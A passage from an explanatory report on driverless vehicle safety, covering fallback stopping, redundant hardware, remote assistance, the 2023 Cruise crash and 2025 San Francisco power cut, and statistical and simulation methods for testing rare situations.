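d = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

and the car stops 4.5 seconds after the trigger. If it kept its speed while waiting 10 seconds for a remote helper, it would travel 200 metres. Even a three-second answer would come after 60 metres, by which point the car could already have stopped.

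The vehicle therefore has to make itself safe first and use the helper's advice afterwards. If the road ahead is clear for 110 metres, it can brake more gently, at 2 m/s², and stop in 10.5 seconds, which gives drivers behind more time to react.

Operators describe the same order of events. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, was one of seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that a truck whose request gets no reply should still carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, a robotaxi developer, similarly said that a car that loses its connection moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop.

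### Hardware for the last few hundred metres

The fault that triggers a fallback can also disable the brakes, so a driverless vehicle needs backups that can bring it to a stop. These backups don't have to be capable of completing the trip.

A backup computer can store a recent stopping path, such as one from a fail-safe planner, and take over if the main computer stops sending signals. Backup brakes must be strong enough to stop the car within its sensor range. If they slow the car at only 2.5 m/s² in the example above, the stopping distance grows from 50 to 90 metres.

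A car needs steering as well as brakes to stop safely on a bend. Suppose it loses its steering at the start of a curve with a radius of 200 metres and continues straight while braking. If it stops after 50 metres, it will be about 6 metres from its intended path, more than the width of a lane. The car therefore needs a second steering motor to keep it on course and a second power supply to run the backup equipment until it stops. It should also have enough power left for its hazard lights and radio link.

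These parts need to be independent of each other. If two braking systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion. If one failure in 100 comes from a shared cause, such as a damaged cable that serves both, the chance rises to about one in 10 million.

In its answer to Markey, Waymo mentions "redundant compute, sensors, and software" without further detail. But a car can misinterpret an unfamiliar scene even when all its hardware is working. A backup computer that runs the same driving model will probably make the same mistake, so it needs a simpler rule for stopping that does not depend on the model's interpretation.

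### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information, advice or permission, but the vehicle still controls its own steering and speed. In remote driving, the person controls both over the network. Remote driving needs a fast and reliable connection because the driver has to react to traffic through delayed video. Another difficulty is "out of the loop syndrome", in which a person who has not been driving has to engage quickly when a complex situation arises (University of Minnesota, *Zhi-Li Zhang Earns $4.25 Million NSF Grant for Autonomous Vehicle Research*).

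What helpers can see and hear varies between companies. At the robotaxi company Zoox, helpers can see and hear what the driving system detects and see what it plans to do, according to Zoox's letter. Motional's helpers can use the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

A vehicle's request for help typically starts with a plan. For instance, a Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point stops, describes the situation and proposes a route. The helper can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked area. The car checks its surroundings again and moves only if it finds the manoeuvre safe. May Mobility's helpers can also authorise actions outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, but the driving system can reject, adjust or delay them.

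The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which his office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way and excludes the time a person needs to think.

| Operator | Where helpers work | Signal delay | Direct control of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | None |
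| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | None |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | None |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | None |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | A 2 mph tool for leaving a fast lane |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | None |

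Tesla gives its helpers the most direct control. They can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less and all other options have failed. Waymo's tool prompts a stopped car to move forward a short distance at a fixed steering angle to get it fully onto the shoulder. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Markey's office argues that the range of delays exposes serious risks and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. That threshold is less relevant to remote assistance, because a stationary car can wait for advice. Total response time matters more, but Waymo says only that its average is "a matter of seconds".

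### Few helpers and many vehicles

Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time in early 2026, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is one helper for about every 43 vehicles if the whole fleet is on the road. So few helpers can cover the fleet because they do not watch the cars continuously. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a helper answers.

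None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the figure commercially sensitive and of little use for judging its system's performance. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how many helpers a fleet needs or how much it depends on them. Motional did report that requests about unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That suggests its cars now handle such obstacles better, although the percentages don't show the total number of requests.

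The companies also told Markey that their driving systems would refuse unsafe advice. Markey's office disputes this. It cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after the car relied on incorrect information from a helper.

This case shows a limit of the vehicle's veto. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it often asks for help because it does not understand the scene. If a helper wrongly tells it that a bus is no longer loading children, and the road ahead is empty, the car has no reason to refuse.

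### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent.

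The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its model predicted she would be out of the way in time. She reached the Nissan's lane and stopped there, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Cruise system's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the system did not account for one. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car.

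The car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact because the system had detected a slipping wheel and entered a degraded mode. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

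According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either pulled over or stayed put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over. Cruise acknowledged when it released the outside reports that a map error contributed. The system did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

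Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that the remote staff or anyone else at Cruise did.

Cruise and Koopman disagree about whether the first impact was avoidable. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. But Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Few human drivers could have reacted that quickly, though a computer could have. The dragging is easier to judge, since Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

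Most of the evidence comes from Cruise's side. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The reports are therefore more convincing where they acknowledge the car's errors than where they defend it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later and recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November. It estimated that a similar fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026. A fleet driving that much with the same fault would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25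 weeks.

Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. It installed the update in its supervised test fleet, but according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

### Waiting after a collision

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after it detects a collision, and that it locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath, before it moves. The risk formula supports this recommendation. If there is a 1% chance that moving will injure someone under the car, r is 0.01. With the earlier motorway figures for being hit while stopped, pulling over is then safer only if the car would otherwise stay where it is for more than about 100 minutes.

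Waiting causes problems too, particularly on a fast road or in front of an ambulance. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because it had been criticized when they blocked traffic in the past.

Waymo's design still allows the car to move before a helper responds. In its letter to Markey, the company says that a collision alert should reach a helper in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car will pull over with or without the helper's confirmation. Waymo may have checks to keep its cars from repeating Cruise's error, but it does not describe any in the letter.

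### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went out across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dark signals with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them.

The cars already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

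An example with partly invented numbers shows how quickly requests can back up. If 70 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If cars send 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach a helper. A fleet with enough helpers for unrelated problems can therefore have too few when one event affects hundreds of cars.

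Stanford CIS published a commentary noting that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car separately may not find the right order.

Waymo paused its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. A software update would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

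The update should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo once considered prudent. It is designed for a kind of event that the company has now experienced. In California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), Koopman asks what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of robotaxis could block the roads. An earthquake might also damage the mobile network, and extra helpers would then be of little use.

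### Vehicles in the way of first responders

On 8 July 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026).

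Some of these failures happen before any fallback begins, because the vehicle does not recognise the scene. In others, stopping creates the hazard. A car that stops in front of a fire station may be stable and undamaged, and so in a minimal risk condition, even though it is blocking a fire engine.

NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called failures to handle them a functional insufficiency, meaning the system cannot do something it needs to do even when nothing is broken. An individual fire may look unlike anything in the training data, but a city fleet will encounter emergency scenes regularly, so its developer can prepare for them.

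The letter set no deadline for fixes. It promised meetings with developers by the end of July and warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. NHTSA's accompanying announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, adds that the agency had started work on performance standards and new safety guidance for automated vehicles.

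Operators have relied partly on training first responders. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 of them to interact with its cars. Training helps firefighters who know the procedure and have time to use it, but it doesn't enable a car to recognise a flare. Waymo's November 2026 update for officers' hand signals addresses a similar gap in its software.

### Limits for helpers and powers for crews

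Senator Markey wants federal rules for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports his concern that helpers, some of them overseas, could create safety, privacy and national security risks. In March 2026, he asked NHTSA to investigate self-driving companies' remote assistance operations (Markey, 2026).

His office argues that helpers should generally hold a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. Waymo replies that it trains them on local American road rules and that a US-based team handles collisions and other complex events. Testing helpers on the kinds of requests they handle, including those about stopped school buses, would provide better evidence than a licence, which would show that they once passed a general driving test. Waymo already certifies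 helpers for each type of request, so a regulator could set the pass mark and check the results.

An opinion article in Streetsblog proposes that remote helpers have defined powers, and that companies log every use of those powers and be able to withdraw them quickly. This is a modest demand, since the companies already keep such logs. Regulators would benefit most from data on how often helpers intervene, how long they take to answer when demand is high, and how often their advice is wrong.

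A complete ban on remote driving would be harder to justify. Tesla argues that direct control at low speed lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field worker. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car travels about 0.3 metres at 2 mph, compared with about 6 metres at 45 mph. A strict speed limit therefore removes much of the danger from delay, but the remote driver still needs to see what is beside and beneath the car.

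Streetsblog also recommends giving authorised people at the scene a reliable way to intervene. Police and fire crews can often see things that neither the car nor a remote helper can. While freeing the pedestrian after the Cruise crash, responders used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep the car still. Letting many people order a car to stay put is fairly safe, although somebody could misuse the command to block a road.

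A command to move needs stronger protection. A thief could imitate a police officer, and a real officer might move a car without knowing that someone is trapped under it. The system would have to verify the person's identity, limit the car to walking pace and keep its own obstacle checks running. Crews would also need a method that works without a mobile connection, such as a secured manual control in the vehicle, because the disasters that strand the most cars may also cut the cars' connection to remote helpers.

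## Testing for situations nobody listed

Developers cannwrite a test for a situation they have not thought of. Driving long distances on public roads gives them the most direct evidence of how a car copes with the unexpected, but showing that the car rarely kills anyone takes too many miles to rely on road driving alone. So they also stage rare events in simulators and on closed tracks, and use statistics to estimate how much their lists of events leave out.

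### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently, at a constant rate r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a fleet has to drive so far that cars with rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r

or about 3 / r. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is about 272 million miles. The estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026). That would raise n to 294 million, though first-half rates are usually lower than full-year ones.

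In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough to demonstrate safety. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence, at least for deaths and injuries.

Fleets have grown since then. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet covers the required 272 million miles in about 16 months, but a single death in that time would raise the requirement to about 431 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the average US rate, that means 8.7 billion miles, which Waymo's fleet would need about 42 years to drive at the same pace.

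The formula also assumes that the cars and the roads stay the same. Each software release changes the cars, so miles from older versions are weaker evidence about the current one. The test roads may not represent the country's roads. Kettering University's *Kettering Students' Published Research Identifies Gaps in Autonomous Vehicle Testing* describes a study of 33 US cities that had begun or committed to testing by 2019. None was rural, while NHTSA's death rate covers all roads.

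Even a clean record is weak evidence of how a car handles any one rare situation. An event that occurs once in a billion miles has a 76% chance of not occurring in 272 million miles. A car that would crash fatally every time it encountered that event could therefore easily pass the test.

### Testing from a catalogue of scenarios

In scenario-based testing, engineers create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen. They begin with a description, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van", and turn it into parameters with ranges. The car's speed might range from 20 to 50 kilometres an hour and the pedestrian's from 1 to 3 metres per second, and the pedestrian might appear 5 to 40 metres away. A test case fixes one value for each parameter.

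Three parameters with ten values each give 1,000 test cases, and eight give 100 million, so testers have to choose a sample. Random sampling wastes many runs on easy cases, while a search algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next case.

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tested Apollo, Baidu's driving system, on scenarios from reconstructed crashes in a Chinese database. The search used a form of simulated annealing, which repeatedly changes the parameters, usually towards more dangerous values. It sometimes accepts a less dangerous case so that it does not get stuck in one part of the range. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios overall and 97% of the crash scenarios, far more than random testing did.

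These percentages measure coverage of a set that Zhou had already defined. The set comes from crashes on Chinese roads, so it is unlikely to contain scenes that people handle easily but a driving network handles badly, such as a film crew's fake tram track. Even full coverage of the set would not show how the car behaves in those scenes.

A test also needs a pass criterion, and "no collision" is too strict. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. If testers left out such cases, the car would get no credit for hitting the pedestrian at 20 kilometres an hour instead of 40.

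### Estimating what the list leaves out

Statisticians can estimate how often a fleet will meet something that is missing from its list. Suppose the fleet logs n unusual events and reviewers sort them into kinds. If f₁ of these kinds occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event belongs to a new kind is

P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) credits the method to Good and Turing and cites Good's 1953 paper.

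Removing one event at random from the log shows why the estimate works. The event's kind is missing from the remaining events only if that kind occurred once, which has probability f₁ / n. The estimate also fits the long-tail formula, in which kind i occurs at rate λ_i per mile. After n miles, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of λ_i n e^(−λ_i n). Dividing by n gives the rate at which the fleet meets new kinds, so engineers can estimate that rate without knowing any of the λ_i.

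If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 40 kinds occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 0.4%, or one in 250. A fleet that logs 50 unusual events a day would meet a new kind about every five days.

The uncertainty can be much larger than the estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

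f₁ / n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

With 10,000 events and δ = 5%, the second term adds a margin of 5.1 percentage points, so the limit is about 5.5%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 25 million events. Testers who check the limit after every event and stop when it looks low enough need a wider margin, because each check is another chance to be wrong. A standard correction for 10,000 checks raises the margin to 8.9 points.

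This limit is cautious. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.6 / n. For 10,000 events, that means a typical error of no more than 0.8 percentage points, which is still twice the estimate in the example.

Good-Turing estimation assumes that events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. This fails when a snowstorm produces hundreds of related events in a day, or when the fleet starts driving in a new city. The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort the events. If they count "object on the road" as one kind, the first mattress adds nothing new, but if they separate mattresses by colour, new kinds keep appearing. Grouping events by the response they require from the car is probably more useful. The log also omits anything that neither the software nor a person noticed.

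One example may not be enough for a model to learn from, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method with a threshold τ, the number of examples needed of each kind of event. The extended method estimates the probability that the next event belongs to a kind with too few examples, including kinds the fleet has already seen a few times.

### Making rare crashes common

A simulator of ordinary traffic produces crashes as rarely as the road does, so it saves fuel but not much testing. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of a traffic episode x in ordinary driving and q(x) its probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. After n test episodes, the estimated crash rate is

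(1/n) × Σ_i c(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

The more the test exaggerates the probability of an episode, the less a crash in that episode counts.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car crashes in 20% of those cases and in no others. Its crash rate is one in 50,000 encounters, so observing 100 crashes would take about 5 million encounters. If the simulated driver cuts in sharply in 50% of encounters, 1,000 encounters produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 again gives one in 50,000. In this example, the test needs 5,000 times fewer encounters.

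Choosing when each simulated driver should misbehave is harder in traffic with many vehicles. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning to do this. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains that the method removes long stretches where everyone behaves as expected and trains the surrounding vehicles only on safety-critical moments. Otherwise, thousands of uneventful decisions would hide the few that affect whether a crash occurs. The researchers also used the method on test tracks in Michigan, where a real car had to react to virtual vehicles.

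They reported needing 99.99% fewer test miles, a reduction by a factor of 10,000, which would cut 272 million miles to about 27,000. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a later simulator that builds on this method, gives a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 for estimating collision rates. The simulator's developers use data on real safety-critical events to set how often each hazard occurs, so that the simulated accident rate matches real statistics.

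In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), one surrounding vehicle becomes more dangerous while the others drive normally. The test gives that vehicle a mixture of two behaviours:

q = ε × ordinary behaviour + (1 − ε) × dangerous behaviour

A stand-in for the tested car predicts which manoeuvres are dangerous, and it may be wrong. Keeping some ordinary behaviour in the mixture limits the effect of its errors. If ε, the share of ordinary behaviour, is 0.1, every manoeuvre remains at least a tenth as likely as in ordinary traffic, so no single decision can have a weight above 10.

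All of these estimates depend on p, the model of ordinary traffic. If p gives a mattress falling from a van a probability of zero, the test will never include one, and the weights cannot correct for this. Bates notes in *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* that the 2023 work mainly varied moving objects and road geometry. Accelerated testing can therefore find rare combinations of behaviour that its designers never wrote down, but the large speed-ups do not apply to kinds of event missing from the traffic model.

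### Simulators that learn from video

Programmers have to build every object in a conventional simulator. A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network that generates what the car's sensors would record next, given what they have recorded so far and what the car does. It can produce scenes that nobody has modelled by hand.

Waymo's World Model starts from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe the scene in words. Simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

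Engineers can also use learned simulation to test variations on real drives. A simulator that only reconstructs a recording fails when the car leaves the recorded route, because the cameras never captured the scene from there. A generative model can fill in the missing views, so engineers can check what would have happened if the car had kept going instead of yielding.

These scenes are useful only if the car behaves in them as it would on the road. Engineers can measure this by running the same event on a track and in the simulator, then comparing which objects the perception software detects, when the car starts to brake and how close it comes to a collision. They should also repeat the track run, because a difference of 0.4 metres between simulator and track means little if two track runs differ by 0.5 metres.

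A simulator can match track results in most cases and still make serious errors. Suppose a car fails 20 of 200 events on a track, and the simulator reproduces 12 of these failures and adds two false ones. Track and simulator agree in 190 cases, or 95%, but the simulator has missed 40% of the real failures. Since developers use simulators mainly to find failures, they should report the share of real failures missed separately.

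Simulations of traffic as a whole need a different check, such as comparing their crashes with real ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that its simulated traffic produced realistic crash rates and a realistic mix of crash types. This supports using the simulator to estimate ordinary crash rates, but not to predict what happens in a flood.

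Waymo gives no figures on how closely its World Model agrees with real outcomes. Such figures would be hard to obtain for the strangest scenes, such as meeting an elephant on the road, because few cars have recorded sensor data from real ones. The model predicts the elephant's lidar data from data on other objects, and a wrong prediction could make the simulated elephant easier to detect than a real one. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, which it describes as its most realistic method. These simulations are based on real scenes, but the model still has to generate the lidar data and any view that the camera did not capture.

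An engineer who prompts a model for an image of an elephant is testing a situation they have already thought of. The model may add details the engineer did not request, and some of these could expose a new weakness. To search more widely, testers could automatically generate many variations and keep those that make the car fail, but someone would then have to check whether each failure came from the car or from an impossible image.

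### Track tests and hidden tests

Closed tracks include things that simulators can get wrong, such as fog, tyres and brakes. In November 2026, Tongji University in Shanghai presented a track system that controls dozens of road users at once. According to City News Service's *Tongji University Unveils World's First Cloud-Controlled Autonomous Driving Test System*, conventional tracks mainly use programmed scenarios with static obstacles, soft dummies and mock vehicles. The road users on Tongji's track respond to the car being tested.

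The cars face six difficult scenarios. In one, pedestrians or animals suddenly appear in fog that impairs both lidar and cameras. In another, vehicles merge into a roundabout. The other road users react, so a developer cannot just tune the car to a fixed sequence of movements. City News Service reports no results or pass criteria, so it is still unknown whether the system can find failures that other tests miss.

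If a test's six scenarios are published, a manufacturer can prepare for them. If it knows that an animal will appear in fog, it can add thousands of such scenes to the training data, and passing the test will then reveal little about how the vehicle would handle a fallen ladder. An examiner can reduce this problem by drawing scenes at random from a collection that the manufacturer has never seen.

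If a car passes 59 such tests in a row, the examiner can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 5% of the tests in the collection. This holds only for the first attempt. A car that fails exactly 5% of tests has about a 5% chance of passing all 59, but if its developer gets ten attempts with fresh scenes, the chance of at least one pass rises to 39%. Examiners therefore have to limit or count attempts. They also have to replace scenes after telling a developer what went wrong, because the developer may train on those scenes.

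Hidden tests cover situations that the developer did not list, but someone else still had to list them. Examiners could cover more by using incidents from other companies' fleets and paying people with no connection to the developer to design difficult scenes.

### A human driver as the pass mark

A car can crash on a track or in a simulator without having driven badly. One way to judge its driving is to put a model of a human driver in the same situation and compare the outcomes. *Introducing Waymo's New Reference Model for Human Collision Avoidance* (Waymo, 2026) describes ReD (Reference Driver), a model meant to represent a careful and competent driver. Waymo developed ReD with TU Delft, a Dutch university, and uses it to assess its own cars. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, represented an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, and mainly predicted when that driver would react.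 ReD also predicts whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both.

In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), the simulated driver estimates distances from how large another vehicle appears and how fast its image grows, instead of receiving exact values. It cannot detect growth below a certain rate. For a given closing speed, doubling the distance cuts the rate of growth to about a quarter, so the driver takes longer to notice that a distant car is braking.

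The model then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane, because a driver who prepared for every physically possible path would swerve away from harmless cars. If the other vehicle breaks a norm, the model gives more weight to paths that break norms.

At each step, the model measures how badly its current plan fits its latest predictions. It adds up this "surprise", and once the total reaches a threshold, it searches for a new plan. Plans score higher if they avoid collisions, keep a safe margin, stay in lane, hold the desired speed and avoid harsh movements. Moving the foot between the accelerator and the brake takes another 0.2 seconds.

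In one simulated run, two cars travelled at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 22.5 metres. The modelled human driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead was braking. If the driver's full response takes 1.4 seconds and both cars brake equally hard, the driver uses up 21 metres of the gap before braking and narrowly avoids a crash. A self-driving car that needed 1.6 seconds would use up 24 metres, crash and fail the test. If the gap were only 15 metres, the modelled driver would crash too, and the examiner could compare impact speeds instead.

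Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data on a car braking ahead, an oncoming car entering the lane, and a car turning into the driver's path without yielding. They adjusted the model's settings by hand for the first two situations and kept them unchanged for the third, so the third test is better evidence that the model generalises. However, all three situations involved one other vehicle on a collision course, and the researchers programmed the relevant traffic norms separately for each.

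Testers therefore cannot yet use the model to set a pass mark for a flooded road or a police officer's hand signals. For such scenes, they could put human volunteers in a driving simulator and use the volunteers' results directly.

A standard based on closely matching people may also be too low. Schumann and colleagues designed the model to reproduce how likely people are to crash as well as how they react. When an oncoming car entered the lane at a medium angle, most volunteers crashed, and the model usually did too. A self-driving car could match that result and still be less safe than it could be. Deciding whether typical volunteers count as "careful and competent" requires a judgment that can't be made from human data.

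Four of the seven researchers who developed the model work for Waymo, which uses it to grade its own cars. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check the model's behaviour. Arkady Zgonnikov of TU Delft argues in IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) that the model makes it possible to set clear, measurable requirements for manufacturers. An independent examiner would need to lock the model's settings before seeing how the cars perform, or a small change in reaction time could turn failures into passes.

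### Breaking parts on purpose

A car with a good driving model may need its fallback so rarely that ordinary tests barely exercise it. Engineers can test the fallback by causing failures deliberately, which is called fault injection. In software, they can freeze a camera image, delay the lidar data or delete an object from the list that the perception system sends to the planner. On a track, they can disconnect a power supply or cut the radio link to remote helpers. They then record how long the car takes to detect the failure, which manoeuvre it performs and where it stops.

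The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. A camera failure on an empty, straight road tests the car very little, but the same failure halfway through a left turn may leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic. Engineers should therefore inject each fault at many points along a route, including some chosen at random.

Engineers need to test the whole fallback process, from detecting a fault to completing a manoeuvre. If a monitor detects 95% of faults, the system chooses a suitable manoeuvre in 98% of those cases, and the car completes 99% of those manoeuvres, the fallback succeeds only about 92% of the time. The steps may also fail together, because dirt that blocks a camera can hide the space where the car plans to stop. With 30 kinds of fault there are 435 possible pairs, so engineers can try every pair in simulation and test the worst ones on a track.

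These tests should also cover remote assistance. Engineers could send the helpers hundreds of simulated requests at once, as happened with real requests during the San Francisco power cut, and measure how long the last car waits. They could also give a car wrong advice, such as permission to pass a school bus that is still loading children, and check whether the car follows it.

### Keeping whole classes out of training

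Injected faults mainly test failures that engineers can name. Developers can test the response to an unfamiliar scene by withholding a class of event from training. They might remove every animal from the recordings, simulations and labels, train the driving model and the monitor on the rest, and then test both on animals. They can then put the animals back, remove floods and repeat the process. *Fail2Drive* also keeps its new scenarios out of training, but a developer that controls its own training data can choose many classes to withhold.

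The test should measure whether the monitor raises an alarm and what the car does next. The alarm threshold should be fixed beforehand on ordinary drives. The test would be especially useful for failure predictors, which learn from recorded mistakes. If a predictor trained without floods still warns of a bad plan at a flooded underpass, it has learned something more general than a list of past failures.

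These tests can overstate how well a model handles new situations if information about the withheld object leaks into training. The model may have seen a withheld animal during general pretraining, or it may have learned from a similar one, as when developers withhold deer but keep horses. Developers can make the test harder by withholding a response instead of an object, for example by removing every training scene in which the right action is to stop and wait. The drops in performance on *Fail2Drive*'s blocked roads suggest that this would expose weaknesses that a new animal would not.

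The number of withheld classes limits what the test can establish. If a car copes with eight of ten classes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar classes it could handle runs from about 44% to 97%. Thousands of clips per class would barely narrow the interval, because they mostly show how the car handles those same ten classes. The calculation also assumes that the classes are a random sample of the situations a car may meet on the road, but a developer can withhold only classes it already knows about.

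Retraining a large model for every withheld class is expensive, and none of the retrained versions is the one that will be released. The release version normally trains on all the classes, which probably makes it better but leaves no withheld class to test it on. New events on the road can serve that purpose instead. If the developer saves the monitor's score and the car's planned path before adding an event to the training data, it has a record of how the released software handled something that was new to it.

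## Safety cases and approval rules

No test programme covers every situation, so a developer who removes the human driver has to argue that the vehicle will be safe in situations nobody has tested. Engineers set out this argument in a safety case. New United Nations rules make the safety case central to approval, while US federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles without submitting one. Waymo's crash record is now among the strongest evidence a developer can offer, but it comes mostly from ordinary driving.

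### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. The argument explains why the evidence, such as test results or design documents, supports the claim. The case should also record the remaining doubt and the reasons for accepting it. Sidley describes the safety case in the UN draft in similar terms.

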